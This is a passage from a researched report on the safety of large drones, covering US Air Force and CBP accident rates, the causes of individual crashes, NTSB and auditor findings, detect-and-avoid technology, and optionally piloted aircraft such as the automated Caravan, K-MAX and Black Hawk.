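However, the Reaper's manufacturer and many of its crews had already learned from years of Predator crashes, which don't appear in the Reaper's record. The Reaper was also designed about 25 years after the F-16. A fairer test of whether drones in general matured quickly would start with the Predator, and most of the advantage then disappears.

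Some of the Air Force's arguments were weaker. In an interview reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, a Predator commander named Montgomery called it "unfair" to regard the type's accident rate as high. He said an average F-16 wing flew about 15,000 hours a year in combat, and his Predators flew about ten times as much. The extra flying explains why people heard about so many crashes, but it doesn't explain a high accident rate, because a rate per 100,000 hours already allows for it. At the Predator's rate of 6.6 accidents per 100,000 hours, flying 150,000 hours would produce about ten accidents a year, while an F-16 wing with the same rate would have about one. A busy schedule could raise the rate only indirectly, for example by tiring crews or leaving less time for maintenance.

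Montgomery also said that the Predator's accident rate was falling faster than the F-16's had. This may well be true, but the Predator's rate had further to fall because it started very high.

In fiscal 2011, the Air Force's drones had 13 Class A mishaps, or 3.8 per 100,000 flight hours. A Safety Center analyst said this rate was "currently lower" than the F-16's, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*. But in the five years around 2011, the F-16's rate was 1.96, and the Reaper's was about 60% higher than that. The analyst's claim makes more sense as a comparison with the F-16's whole history, including its early crashes.

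### Hours, flights and engines

Even an accurate accident rate per flight hour can mislead if two aircraft spend their hours differently. A Reaper may circle at a steady height for most of a day. An F-16 flight often lasts about an hour and a half, much of it spent on hard manoeuvres, so the F-16 takes off and lands more often per hour flown, and there is little time to correct a mistake during either.

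If the average Reaper sortie lasts 20 hours and the average F-16 flight 1.5, their rates of 3.17 and 1.96 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours become about 63 and 3 per 100,000 flights. The Reaper's mishap rate is then about 20 times the F-16's per flight, compared with 1.6 times per hour. The better measure depends on the type of accident, because engine wear depends mostly on hours flown and landing accidents mostly on the number of landings. A service with short flights would make many more landings per hour than the Reaper, so the Reaper's hourly rate could understate that service's risk.

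The number of engines also affects accident rates. The Air Force's crewed fleet includes transport aircraft with two or four engines, which can usually land safely after losing one, while the Reaper has only one engine. Part of the gap between drones and crewed aircraft therefore comes from the design of the aircraft and would remain even with a pilot on board. The F-16, which also has a single engine, is a better comparison than the whole crewed fleet.

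The Air Force also accepts more risk with aircraft that have nobody on board. Reapers get no check flight after an engine change, for example. General Atomics sells pods that protect Reapers against missiles, but Houston Cantwell, a retired general who oversaw Reaper pilots, told Task & Purpose that until the Iran war nobody had thought them worth the investment. He would much rather lose drones than send a hundred aircraft to rescue one pilot. This is a sensible choice for a military commander, but it means that a high accident rate may partly reflect how much the Air Force was willing to spend, which makes it harder to tell how much remote control contributed.

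The Class A classification is also a crude measure of how dangerous a crash would be for people on board. A Reaper that breaks up on a mountainside and one that lands hard in a desert count equally if both are beyond repair. Fighter pilots can sometimes eject, as the pilots of three jets did in fiscal 2023.

### What causes the crashes

In 2004, Kevin Williams, a researcher at the FAA, reviewed drone accidents from the US Army, Navy and Air Force. He sorted the causes into human factors, maintenance, aircraft failure and unknown, and could assign more than one to the same accident. Human factors played a part in 21% of accidents with the Army's small Shadow and 68% of those with the Predator, and the other types fell in between. For most types, mechanical and electrical failures were more common than human error.

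The wide range is probably more useful than any average. The drones had very different controls, and Williams concluded that analyzing those controls and the procedures for using them could have predicted many of the accidents. He also had to rely partly on his own judgement to sort the accidents, and some types of drone had only a few.

An error in a flight plan caused one accident in his review. In December 1999, a Global Hawk had landed at Edwards Air Force Base in California when its stored plan commanded it to taxi at 155 knots. It ran off the paved surface and was badly damaged. Planning errors like this, which can cause an accident without any mistake at the manual controls, matter more as automation takes over the flying.

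In 2006, Tvaryanas, whose studies of tired Predator crews appeared earlier, and two colleagues examined 221 US military drone mishaps from 1994 to 2003. About 60% involved human factors in operating the aircraft. The researchers traced errors back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation, and found recurring problems at these levels in more than half of the mishaps. In the Air Force, crew errors were linked to equipment design and other factors. The double-purpose lever at Nogales is a good example of such a design problem.

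The 60% figure can include accidents that also involved a mechanical failure, since an engine can fail and the crew can then make things worse. Someone who looks for organisational causes will also tend to find more of them than someone who stops at the broken part. Both studies cover old drones, many of which a pilot had to land by hand, so the shares may be quite different today.

In a larger and more recent count, Washington Post reporters identified 418 major US military drone accidents between September 2001 and the end of 2013, 194 of them Class A. They found four recurring problems: crews could not see hazards coming, pilots made mistakes, parts kept failing, and communication links were unreliable.

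None of these studies counts the flights that a ground crew saved, such as the Coast Guard flight of 2004, whose crew restarted the engine. A flight whose crew notices falling oil pressure and lands early may not appear in the accident figures. Measuring how much human supervision helps would require data on how often crews stepped in and how often that worked, which the Air Force's accident rates don't include.

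Many of the accidents began with a broken or badly fitted part in the engine or propeller system. Air & Space Forces Magazine described two early ones. In October 2008, a Predator crashed near Ali Base in Iraq after a bearing, apparently used beyond its design limits, failed and the propeller went into reverse thrust. In March 2009, a Reaper crashed at Fort Irwin in California because of a wrongly assembled valve in its oil system. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation*, another Reaper's engine exceeded its operating limits about nine and a half hours into a flight over the Africa region in May 2023, and the crew shut the engine down.

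On 16 December 2024, a crew from a Missouri squadron was operating a Reaper in the European region when it suddenly lost thrust and speed and began to descend. The coupling that allowed the engine to turn the propeller had failed. The aircraft fell into the Mediterranean, a loss of $13.1 million.

General Atomics thought that a retaining ring in the coupling had most likely failed. The investigators couldn't confirm this because nobody could recover the wreckage, but they noted that this type of ring had a history of excessive wear and failure. Maintenance crews were supposed to replace the ring after 3,000 flight hours, and it had reached only about half that. A more attentive pilot almost certainly would not have prevented the accident, but replacing the ring sooner might have, if General Atomics was right.

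Software faults also cause accidents. In April 2026, an autopilot fault caused an accident with a YFQ-42A, a jet-powered drone that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. It was still a test aircraft, so the accident is weak evidence of how often a mature autopilot fails. But unlike a worn ring, which usually threatens one aircraft at a time, a software fault may be present in every aircraft of a type, and an operator who found one might have to ground the whole fleet until engineers corrected it.

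## Border-patrol drones in civil airspace

The Air Force does much of its Reaper flying over war zones or in airspace that the military controls. CBP flies nearly the same aircraft over the United States, in airspace also used by airliners, helicopters and private aeroplanes. Of existing programmes, CBP's is probably the most likely to show how a large drone fits into everyday air traffic.

CBP's drones are public aircraft, however, so the FAA's ordinary rules on crew licences, aircraft certification and maintenance don't apply to them. The FAA decides where and under what conditions they may fly, but CBP has to supervise its own safety. After the Nogales crash, the NTSB found that CBP's staff lacked the engineering and maintenance knowledge to check the manufacturer's work. Years of safe flying could therefore show that CBP runs these aircraft well, but not that they meet civil design standards.

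### The fleet and its work

CBP tested two Israeli-designed drones in 2004 and early 2005 before choosing the Predator B in August 2005, according to *The Customs and Border Protection MQ-9 Program* by the blogger ameliairheart. CBP had bought 11 Predator Bs and lost two by the time its parent department's watchdog, the DHS Office of Inspector General, published its audit, *U.S. Customs and Border Protection's Unmanned Aircraft System Program Does Not Achieve* (2014).

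GAO's *Border Security* (2017) reports that the fleet still had nine aircraft in fiscal 2016. Crews launched and landed them at Sierra Vista in Arizona, Corpus Christi in Texas and Grand Forks in North Dakota. Crews at a fourth centre, in Jacksonville, Florida, flew aircraft launched from the other three, much as an Air Force mission crew does.

From fiscal 2013 to 2016, the fleet flew 20,780 hours, an average of 5,195 a year, so the average aircraft was in the air less than 7% of the time. About two-thirds of the hours went to law enforcement, such as finding people crossing the border illegally. Another 16% went to patrols beyond US territory, mostly against drug smuggling, and 14% to training.

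The programme is still running. CBP's flight logs from March 2024 to March 2025 include 50 flights in support of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to 404 Media's *CBP Flew Drones to Help ICE 50 Times in Last Year*, which also reported that Predators flew over protests in Los Angeles. In UAS Magazine's *Safeguarding America* (2024), CBP described its longer-winged version of the Predator, which can remove ice in flight and stay up for more than 30 hours. In May 2026, CBP asked companies whether they could operate and maintain its fleet, according to a government notice reposted on Govly (2026).

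The Coast Guard has long helped CBP fly the maritime version. It now plans to spend about $266 million on as many as four unarmed MQ-9s of its own, according to Air Force Times' *Coast Guard to get first MQ-9 drones* (2025).

### Five lost aircraft

The NTSB has investigated at least five accidents in which CBP lost a Predator B. Nobody was hurt in any of them.

| Date | Place | What happened | Main cause, according to the NTSB |
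|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2006 | Nogales, Arizona | The engine stopped when the pilot changed consoles | The pilot did not use the checklist, and no instructor was present |
| 27 January 2014 | Off San Diego, California | The crew ditched the aircraft in the sea | The starter-generator failed |
| 15 May 2020 | San Angelo, Texas | The aircraft bounced on a practice landing and caught fire | The pilot did not raise the nose enough before touchdown |
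| 13 November 2020 | Sierra Vista, Arizona | The landing gear hit a trench on the runway | The pilot chose the wrong automatic landing profile |
| 15 May 2023 | Elgin, Arizona | The aircraft flew into a hillside | The pilot lost awareness of the aircraft's situation |

The 2014 aircraft had taken off from Sierra Vista and was patrolling off southern California when its generator failed. About an hour later, at 11:18 p.m., the crew deliberately put it down in the Pacific, according to the accident database Aviation Safety Network. The crew was flying the $12 million aircraft from Texas, according to an Associated Press report in the Las Vegas Sun (2014).

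CBP said the drone that made an emergency sea landing off San Diego could not have returned to Sierra Vista. A ship brought the wreck to San Diego, and CBP grounded its other drones, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Border-surveillance drone makes ‘emergency’ sea landing off San Diego* (2014). CBP lifted the grounding order a week later but released the paperwork only after an appeal, according to Musgrave's *Customs and Border Protection refuses to disclose what its drone was doing*. In the finding reproduced in RecallCheck's *General Atomics MQ-9*, the NTSB attributes the accident to the failed starter-generator but doesn't explain why it failed.

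Landing in San Diego, about 20 miles away, would have meant flying an aircraft with a failing power supply over a city, and Predator Bs at that time normally needed a specialised crew near the runway. Bringing the aircraft down in the sea was presumably the safest choice for everyone on the ground. With passengers on board, the crew would have needed a runway it could reach on the remaining battery power, and the means to land there.

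The first aircraft lost in 2020 crashed because of a hand-flying error. The pilot abandoned one practice landing, and on the next attempt the aircraft touched down nose first, according to Aviation Safety Network (2023). It then bounced repeatedly until it struck the runway hard and burned. Remote pilots are especially prone to this error because they cannot feel the aircraft sink.

Automatic landing would probably have prevented that accident, but it was involved in the next one, at Sierra Vista. Builders had closed off the start of the runway, so the aircraft had to touch down further along. A trainee chose a stored landing profile that did not allow for this, and neither the trainee nor the instructor noticed during the checks, according to Aviation Accidents App's *Aviation Accident Summary WPR21LA054*. The pilot tried to climb away just before touchdown, too late to clear a trench. The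 computer had correctly followed a faulty plan, as in the case of the Global Hawk that taxied at 155 knots.

The 2023 crash happened just before an automatic landing was due to begin. The pilot had been descending towards Sierra Vista in circles to avoid cloud and stay inside an assigned block of airspace, but the circles drifted north towards the Mustang Mountains. The autopilot was set to descend to 5,700 feet, which was the right height for the airport but too low for the hills on the way. The sensor operator saw rising ground on his screen and called it out, and the pilot turned left, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident General Atomics MQ-9 Reaper N31EJ, Monday 15 May 2023*. The video then went black. Airliners carry equipment that compares their position with a terrain map and sounds a warning, which would be particularly useful to a crew that has only a camera's view.

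### The loss rate

CBP lost one aircraft in the 20,780 hours that GAO counted, a rate of 4.8 per 100,000 hours. Because this estimate rests on a single loss, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.1 to 27 per 100,000 hours.

Using the whole programme gives a better estimate, although we have to guess the total hours. If CBP flew 5,195 hours in each of the 18 fiscal years from 2006 to 2023, it flew about 93,500 hours in all. Five losses would then be a rate of 5.3 per 100,000 hours, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 12.5. The guess seems reasonable because the aircraft that crashed in 2023 had flown 10,416 hours, and nine aircraft with that many hours would total about 94,000.

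Accidents destroyed 1.61 Air Force Reapers per 100,000 flight hours. CBP's five losses would match that rate only if it had flown about 310,000 hours, or more than 17,000 a year. In its busiest year in GAO's figures, it flew 5,540. If CBP had flown 93,500 hours at the Air Force's loss rate, it would have had about a one in 50 chance of losing five or more aircraft. CBP's loss rate was therefore probably higher than the Air Force's, but the difference can't be calculated without CBP's full flight hours.

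The number of aircraft lost is not quite certain either. The blogger ameliairheart lists the San Angelo aircraft as still in service in 2021, but the NTSB's record that fire destroyed it is more credible. San Angelo LIVE! reported that an MQ-9 seemed to have crash-landed near the city's airport on a Sunday, but none of the five accidents above happened on a Sunday.

Two of the five aircraft were lost while pilots were practising or learning to land, although training took up only about a seventh of the flying hours. This fits the earlier point that hours are a poor measure of landing risk. None of the five accidents began with an accidental loss of the command link. Three began with human mistakes while both the link and the aircraft were working. The other two began with equipment faults, a frozen console at Nogales and a failed generator off San Diego. At Nogales, the pilot's response to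 the fault stopped the engine.

### The 22 recommendations

The NTSB sent 17 of its recommendations after Nogales to CBP and five to the FAA. They fall into four groups.

| Theme | Number | What the NTSB wanted | Evidence of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 7 | No accidental engine shutdowns; a cure for console lock-ups; clearer warnings; emergency power for essential equipment; a way to restart the engine without direct radio | Engineers proposed blocking a console switch when the levers disagree |
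| Pilots | 3 | Practice in emergencies; training on lost-link routes; a backup pilot nearby | New training by October 2007, but gaps in November 2008 |
| Air traffic coordination | 6 | Safer lost-link routes; regular meetings with controllers; normal emergency procedures; recordings of conversations | Little public evidence |
| Safety management | 6 | Proper maintenance, expert oversight and spare parts; a safety plan; incident reports to the FAA | The FAA began requiring reports of problems such as lock-ups |

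The coordination recommendations came from what happened after the engine stopped in the Nogales accident. The aircraft switched off its transponder to save power, so controllers could no longer see its altitude. Six minutes later it disappeared from radar completely. The pilot reported the lost link but not that the aircraft had descended out of its reserved airspace.

According to the NTSB, CBP had also changed the lost-link route without telling the controllers, who had not studied the old route either. They expected the drone to fly home because it had done so on earlier occasions. A supervisor waited about 45 minutes for news of the landing and then did not know what to do. A contractor had designed CBP's lost-link routes without a standard method for keeping them away from towns.

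The NTSB praised CBP in 2007 for reviewing its programme and writing new policies, procedures and training. But on 6 November 2008, a Predator B left the runway at Sierra Vista after a hard landing on a pilot's test flight. Investigators partly blamed a lack of training standards for using one of the aircraft's cameras, according to findings reproduced by RecallCheck. The FAA temporarily suspended CBP's pilot training. After it resumed, another Predator B was damaged in a hard landing in February 2009, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Hard landing Accident General Atomics MQ-9 Predator B CBP-108*. At least one important recommendation was therefore only partly in place more than a year later.

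By 2020, CBP was using automatic landing, which could in principle let a drone that lost its control link land on a runway instead of crashing. Outsiders can't easily check whether CBP's lost-link plans provide for this, because the agency treats their details as security-sensitive.

The clearest change was to the legal definition of an aircraft accident. In 2006, it required somebody to have boarded the aircraft. In 2010, the NTSB extended it to cover serious damage to large uncrewed aircraft, so investigators no longer had to argue about whether a crash like the one at Nogales counted as an accident.

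### What the auditors found

Government auditors examined the drones' cost-effectiveness, not their safety, but their findings still show how hard it is to keep remotely piloted aircraft in the air.

The DHS Office of Inspector General (2012) found that CBP had not planned for the resources its fleet needed. According to ABC News' *Audit Finds Problems With DHS Drone Program Management* (2012), CBP flew 3,909 of the 7,336 hours it had scheduled in a year and had too few ground control stations to operate safely. The auditors advised CBP to postpone further purchases.

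The 2014 audit was more critical. CBP had planned to fly four 16-hour patrols a day by fiscal 2013, or 23,296 hours a year, but flew 5,102 hours. CBP blamed tight budgets, which left it short of staff and spare parts, as well as flight restrictions and weather.

By GAO's count, CBP flew 93% of the hours it aimed for over the next few years. That improvement came mainly from lower targets.

| Fiscal year | Hours flown | Target hours | Hours above or below target |
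|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,110 | 4,995 | 115 above |
| 2014 | 4,615 | 6,000 | 1,385 below |
| 2015 | 5,515 | 6,000 | 485 below |
| 2016 | 5,540 | 5,300 | 240 above |

In the same four years, CBP launched 69% of its scheduled missions. Weather stopped 20%, maintenance 5% and a lack of crew 4%. The inspector general reported that CBP did not fly in thunderstorms, high winds or cloud cover, and concluded that the agency's long-term goal of flying around the clock was unattainable. The newer wings with de-icing may help, but not with thunderstorms.

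CBP and its auditors also disagreed about the cost of flying the drones. CBP calculated that each flight hour in fiscal 2013 cost $2,468, counting maintenance, fuel and satellite time. The inspector general included all other costs, such as staff, equipment and depreciation, and calculated $12,255. Staff alone cost about $3,360 an hour, more than CBP's entire figure.

CBP replied that leaving out salaries was standard practice and that other budgets paid for some of the items. Leaving these costs out is reasonable for tracking fuel and repairs from year to year, but the resulting figure can't show whether a drone is cheaper than a crewed aircraft. For fiscal 2015, GAO reported $5,878 an hour under a standard departmental method, so the hourly cost depends heavily on which expenses one counts.

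The results were hard to measure too. CBP credited its drones with 2,161 of the 120,939 arrests in the Tucson area in fiscal 2013, or 1.8%, and with 111 of 154,453 in the Rio Grande Valley. Border agents in Arizona told the auditors that they would probably have found those people anyway with equipment on the ground. CBP objected that drones are meant to detect people, and that a drone is credited with an arrest only if it stays until the end. The objection is fair, but CBP had not set a better measure.

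The inspector general, John Roth, wanted CBP to reconsider spending $443 million on 14 more aircraft. CBP said it had no plans to buy any except a replacement for the one it had ditched, although the auditors had found a written acquisition plan. Roth said publicly that there was no evidence that the drones made the border more secure, and CBP tweeted that it rejected the audit's portrayal of its programme, according to AIN's *IG Slams U.S. Customs and Border Protection Drone Program* (2015). Roth's statement went further than the audit, which accepted that the drones contributed to border security but found the programme's effectiveness unproven.

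A departmental study in 2016 recommended keeping the fleet at nine aircraft, partly because CBP had trouble finding enough pilots and maintenance staff. In 2017, GAO found that only the Arizona centre had written procedures for coordinating flights with other agencies, and that the centres recorded their missions inconsistently. CBP accepted all five of GAO's recommendations.

### Replacing the pilot's eyes

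A pilot's duty to look out for other aircraft, called "see and avoid", applies whenever the weather allows, even under air traffic control. People are not very good at it, because an aircraft on a collision course seems to stay at the same point in the windscreen until it is close. An aircraft with nobody in the cockpit needs another way to do this, though the replacement doesn't have to be perfect to match a human pilot.

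Drone operators first relied on keeping other aircraft away. In 2006, the FAA reserved a band of airspace along the southern border between 14,000 and 16,000 feet, mainly at night, and CBP's Predator flew in the middle of it. Other pilots had to contact air traffic control before entering. This protected people only while the drone stayed inside the band, and at Nogales the five-tonne drone glided out of the bottom with its transponder off.

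Reserved airspace can also create new risks. The pilot in the 2023 crash was circling partly to stay inside the assigned block, which kept the drone away from other traffic but put it near a mountain. Reserved airspace is also scarce. According to GAO, the Marine Corps usually let CBP into its restricted airspace near Yuma, Arizona, for no more than an hour a day.

CBP conducts most of its drone flights under an FAA *certificate of waiver or authorization*, which lists where a drone may fly and on what conditions. In 2017, CBP's certificates covered corridors within 100 miles of the northern border and 25 to 60 miles of the southern one, excluding urban areas. To fly anywhere else, CBP had to request a change or a new certificate. One certificate allowed landing practice at Sierra Vista only when no other aircraft were in the airport's traffic area, according to RecallCheck.

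A *chase aircraft* offers more freedom. A crewed aeroplane follows the drone, and an observer on board watches for traffic and warns the remote pilot by radio. This works, but it requires an extra aircraft and crew, and few chase pilots could follow a drone for an entire 20-hour patrol.

*Ground radar* can do the same job around an airfield. An operator watches the screen and tells the remote pilot when to wait or turn. The US Army has installed such systems at several bases so that its drones can reach restricted airspace nearby. The systems work only within the radar's range, and hills can hide low-flying aircraft from it.

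### Detect and avoid, step by step

An onboard detect-and-avoid system can be used wherever the drone flies. It has to detect the other aircraft, track it, predict where it will go, alert the pilot and manoeuvre the drone out of the way.

A drone detects other aircraft most easily when they have transponders. It can pick up the positions they broadcast, or send a signal and time the reply. Many gliders, balloons and older light aircraft have no transponder, so the drone also needs radar or cameras. Radar measures distance well and works through most cloud, but it is heavy and uses a lot of power. Cameras are lighter but can't see through cloud.

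A single detection is only a dot and might be a bird or a false echo. The computer links repeated detections into a track, which gives the other aircraft's speed and direction. It also has to recognise when two sensors have detected the same object. It then extends both flight paths forward to predict how close the aircraft will come.

A computer needs a numerical definition of "too close" because it can't use a pilot's sense of what is comfortable. Under a common US standard for large drones away from airports, two aircraft are no longer "well clear" if they are about 35 seconds or less from passing within 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically of each other. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The difference between the two thresholds gives the pilot room for a late or imperfect turn.

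The system alerts the pilot in stages. An early alert leaves time to agree a change of course with air traffic control, while a later warning means the pilot should turn at once and explain afterwards. The display also shows which headings and altitudes are safe, because the pilot can't look out of a cockpit to judge.

If a drone flying at 150 knots detects a light aircraft on radar six nautical miles away, approaching head-on at 120 knots, the two would meet in 80 seconds. A drone that turns 30 degrees at a normal rate needs about 37 seconds to move 4,000 feet sideways, which leaves the computer and the pilot about 43 seconds to track, predict, alert and decide. If the other aircraft is flying at 250 knots, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet, the two would meet in 54 seconds, leaving only 17 seconds for those steps. A two-second satellite delay matters little when 43 seconds are available,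 but it is a noticeable part of 17. A pilot whose attention has drifted could miss the shorter deadline.

Some drones can automatically make the final manoeuvre to avoid a collision, even when the link is lost and the remote pilot can't respond. The drone's computer has to coordinate with the collision-avoidance equipment on the other aircraft so that the two aircraft don't both climb. Once the danger has passed, the drone returns to its route or to the pilot's control.

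### Flying in unreserved airspace

Large drones can mix with airliners most easily at high altitude. Above 18,000 feet in the United States, all aircraft normally fly under instrument flight rules, and controllers keep them apart. Climbing to that altitude is harder. According to San Angelo LIVE!, CBP's drones at San Angelo climb inside a temporary restricted area to about 20,000 feet and then head for the border.

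In June 2018, NASA flew a modified Predator B called Ikhana through ordinary Californian airspace without a chase aircraft, using onboard radar and transponder equipment to detect traffic. It flew among airliners at about 20,000 feet, then descended to altitudes where private pilots may fly without talking to a controller. This was the first such flight by a large drone in the United States, and it showed that the equipment could detect other aircraft in place of a pilot watching for them. But it was a single, carefully planned flight that required special permission from the FAA.

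CBP told GAO in 2017 that it seldom flew in southern California because of the heavy airline traffic around Los Angeles and San Diego. It flew over Los Angeles in 2025, so its access has evidently grown. The flights are limited evidence that its drones can detect other aircraft, however, because a Predator flying high over a city can rely on controllers to keep it separated from them.

Britain has gone further in approving the aircraft itself. In 2025, its military regulator certified the Protector, its version of the MQ-9B, to fly over populated areas. The certification concerns the risk that the aircraft will fail and hit people on the ground, which is separate from the problem of avoiding other aircraft.

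A large drone with good detect-and-avoid equipment can now fly among other aircraft at high altitude and pass through lower airspace on the way up or down, but in the United States it still needs FAA permission for where it flies. The lowest few thousand feet remain the most difficult because helicopters and light aeroplanes may appear from behind hills or buildings, radar echoes from the ground can hide a small aircraft, and a drone on its landing approach has little room to turn or descend.

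## Optionally piloted aircraft and what flights with a safety pilot show

The Predator and the Reaper never had a cockpit. Engineers can also take an ordinary aeroplane or helicopter, add equipment that lets a computer and a ground crew fly it, and keep the pilot's seat. A pilot can then ride along while the company tests the automation. Joby, Reliable Robotics and Merlin have converted the Cessna Caravan in this way. Their flights show quite a lot about what the equipment can do, but much less about how often it would fail without a pilot aboard.

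### Converting a crewed aircraft

In a Caravan, cables connect the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. An ordinary autopilot uses small motors, called actuators, to pull some of these cables. To automate a whole flight, engineers also have to give the computer control of the engine, flaps, brakes and nose-wheel steering.

A fly-by-wire aircraft is easier to convert because the pilot's stick already sends electrical signals to a computer, which commands the actuators. Engineers can feed in commands from a second computer without adding many moving parts, but they have to make sure a fault in the new computer can't spread to the old one.

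The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the company Dzyne tried a third method on a small Cessna. They replaced the pilot's seat with a robot that worked the plane's normal controls and read its instruments. The plane flew over the remote Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to Fortune (2020).

Besides the actuators, the kit includes avionics, software, mechanisms, a communications system and a remote command interface, according to I-Connect007's *Reliable Robotics Makes History Flying Autonomous Passenger Airplanes Over Populated Regions*. The flight computer combines satellite navigation with inertial, air-pressure and other sensors to determine the aircraft's position, height, speed and angle. Designers commonly install several computers and compare their outputs, so that one faulty computer can't steer the aircraft.

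The person on the ground usually gives the aircraft instructions instead of steering it with a stick. A NASA photo shows Danah Tommalieh, a pilot and engineer at Reliable, in Mountain View, California, entering a flight plan for a Caravan at Hollister airport before a test.

The pilot on board needs a way to override the automation. A button on the yoke can disconnect the actuators, and a clutch can let them slip if the pilot pushes hard enough. If both fail, the pilot can cut the actuators' power with a switch or circuit breaker. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot can't override the computer by force, so the override depends on electronics that must keep working when the automation fails.

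### Who has priority

The FAA requires the pilot in command of an optionally piloted aircraft to be on board, so the natural order of priority is that pilot, then the ground crew, then the computer. This order also protects against a hijacked command link, because the pilot can disconnect it.

Giving the onboard pilot's inputs priority works poorly if the pilot faints and slumps over the yoke, because a system that treats every push on the controls as an override would hand the aircraft to an unconscious person. Designers could let the ground crew take over in this case, but a hijacker could use the same function to lock out a healthy pilot. Requiring the pilot to confirm the override now and then might help, though it adds another thing that can go wrong.

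Deciding whether the ground crew or the computer should have priority is harder. Before the 2023 crash at Elgin, a computer with a terrain map could have stopped the aircraft from descending to the height the pilot had set. But if a faulty sensor makes the computer block a good command, the ground crew needs a way to override it.

Airlines have had to settle a similar conflict. In July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. The passenger jet's collision-avoidance system instructed the crew to climb, while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They descended, and so did the cargo jet, whose crew was following its own system. The jets collided, killing all 71 people on board. ICAO later clarified that pilots should follow the system over the controller. When a conflict must be resolved in seconds, a fixed rule that everyone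 knows may matter more than who has the better judgement.

All these rules change when no pilot is aboard. The ground crew has the highest authority while the link works, and no one can override the computer when the link is lost.

### The K-MAX in Afghanistan

The K-MAX, a single-seat helicopter Kaman built to lift heavy loads on a cable, is the best example of a converted aircraft doing a real job with nobody on board. Lockheed Martin and Kaman automated it, and the US Marine Corps sent two to Afghanistan to supply remote outposts, partly to keep trucks off roads where insurgents planted bombs. The first delivery was in December 2011. The Marines had planned a six-month trial but kept the helicopters there until May 2014.

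In that time, the K-MAX flew about 1,900 sorties and moved more than 4.5 million pounds (2,000 tonnes) of cargo, or roughly 2,400 pounds a sortie. It followed programmed routes, mostly at night, while operators on the ground monitored it and could step in.

One of the two helicopters crashed on 5 June 2013 while delivering a load of about 2,000 pounds. The mission plan assumed a headwind at the delivery point, but the helicopter met a tailwind. It became unstable, the load began to swing, and the helicopter hit the ground. Nobody was hurt. Investigators thought a more recent weather report or an earlier takeover could have prevented the crash.

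Kaman gave the K-MAX bulging side windows so that its pilot can lean over and watch the load. A pilot on board would probably have seen and felt the swinging before the ground operators understood it. The accident involved an outdated plan and a late takeover, two problems that have also occurred with purpose-built drones.

One crash in 1,900 sorties is too few to give a precise rate. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 340 sorties to one in 75,000. Flying slung loads into a war zone is also much more dangerous than flying between two airports. The K-MAX shows that a converted aircraft can do useful work for years without a pilot on board, but not that it can do so as safely as passengers would expect.

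### The automated Black Hawk

The Black Hawk, the US Army's standard transport helicopter, normally has two pilots. In 2014, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme to develop add-on automation for existing military aircraft. Sikorsky, which makes the Black Hawk, fitted one with its MATRIX system. Pilots can fly the helicopter themselves, share the work with the computer or let the computer fly alone.

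The converted Black Hawk first flew in 2019 with pilots on board. On 5 February 2022, it flew for 30 minutes over Fort Campbell in Kentucky with nobody in it. That October, again without a crew, it carried medical supplies and a load slung beneath it during Army trials in Arizona.

Sikorsky spent nearly three years flying with pilots before flying with the cockpit empty. In 2025, it presented a Black Hawk with no cockpit, using the space for cargo doors and a ramp. This makes the helicopter more useful for freight, but to test new software with a safety pilot aboard, Sikorsky would have to use a version that still has seats.

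### Joby, Reliable and Merlin

In 2020, Fortune reported that the company Xwing had flown an automated Caravan with a pilot ready to take back control. Joby later bought Xwing's autonomy business, and in September 2026 Joby's Caravan crossed the United States, still with a safety pilot.

The aircraft left Concord, California, on 7 September and reached North Carolina's Outer Banks on 14 September, according to *Autonomous airplane completes first cross-country flight* (Paul, 2026). *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (Joby Aviation, 2026) gives the distance as 3,199 miles and describes the taxiing, take-offs and landings as automatic. Staff in California and at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina supervised from up to 2,323 miles away. The route included a busy airport in Phoenix and detours around thunderstorms. Joby says the safety pilot made no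 control inputs on this eastbound crossing.

In both 2025 and 2026, a computer flew the aircraft with a pilot on board, but some press accounts gave the impression that there was no pilot. Komando (2026), in *Look, Ma, no pilot*, told readers that nobody was flying on board, which is wrong if it means that the aircraft carried no pilot. Paul's subheading describes the Cessna as managing "without a human pilot", although the photo caption below it mentions one. Likewise, General Aviation News' *Caravan flies 7,000 miles without a pilot* (2025) mentions a safety pilot on board in its text.

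Reliable Robotics has flown aircraft both with and without a pilot on board. In 2023, its Caravan took off from Hollister with nobody on board while a pilot supervised from 50 miles away. The flight took about 12 minutes from the start of taxiing to parking, according to FreightWaves' *Reliable Robotics achieves milestone for uncrewed cargo flight*.

In October 2026, Reliable flew a Caravan at Albuquerque International Sunport in New Mexico, under a federal pilot programme that also includes Joby. The FAA had not specified whether a safety pilot was aboard, according to Ryan's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (2026). AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that there was a safety pilot aboard and that the remote pilot was in Mountain View.

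Reliable Robotics has put a pilot back on board in Albuquerque, which is a much harder place to fly. Its airport is New Mexico's largest commercial airport and handles both military and civilian traffic (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*). The company plans to carry cargo from there to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado, and expects this to become the first commercial regional cargo service by a large uncrewed aircraft in the United States.

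Merlin, a Boston company outside the federal programme, landed its Caravan automatically at the Oshkosh air show in Wisconsin on 17 July 2026. *Merlin Completes Autonomous Landing At EAA AirVenture Oshkosh* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the company has made hundreds of autonomous flights at test sites. Walsh doesn't say who was on board at Oshkosh, so the landing is not evidence of uncrewed flight.

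New Zealand's regulator has reviewed how Merlin verified its software for flight control and automated communication, according to *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026). Communication matters here because talking to controllers is one of the jobs a safety pilot can take on without anyone noticing. Merlin and the aircraft maker Textron have also proposed an uncrewed military freight version of the twin-engine SkyCourier (Ryan, *Textron, Merlin Unveil Autonomous SkyCourier Concept*, 2026).

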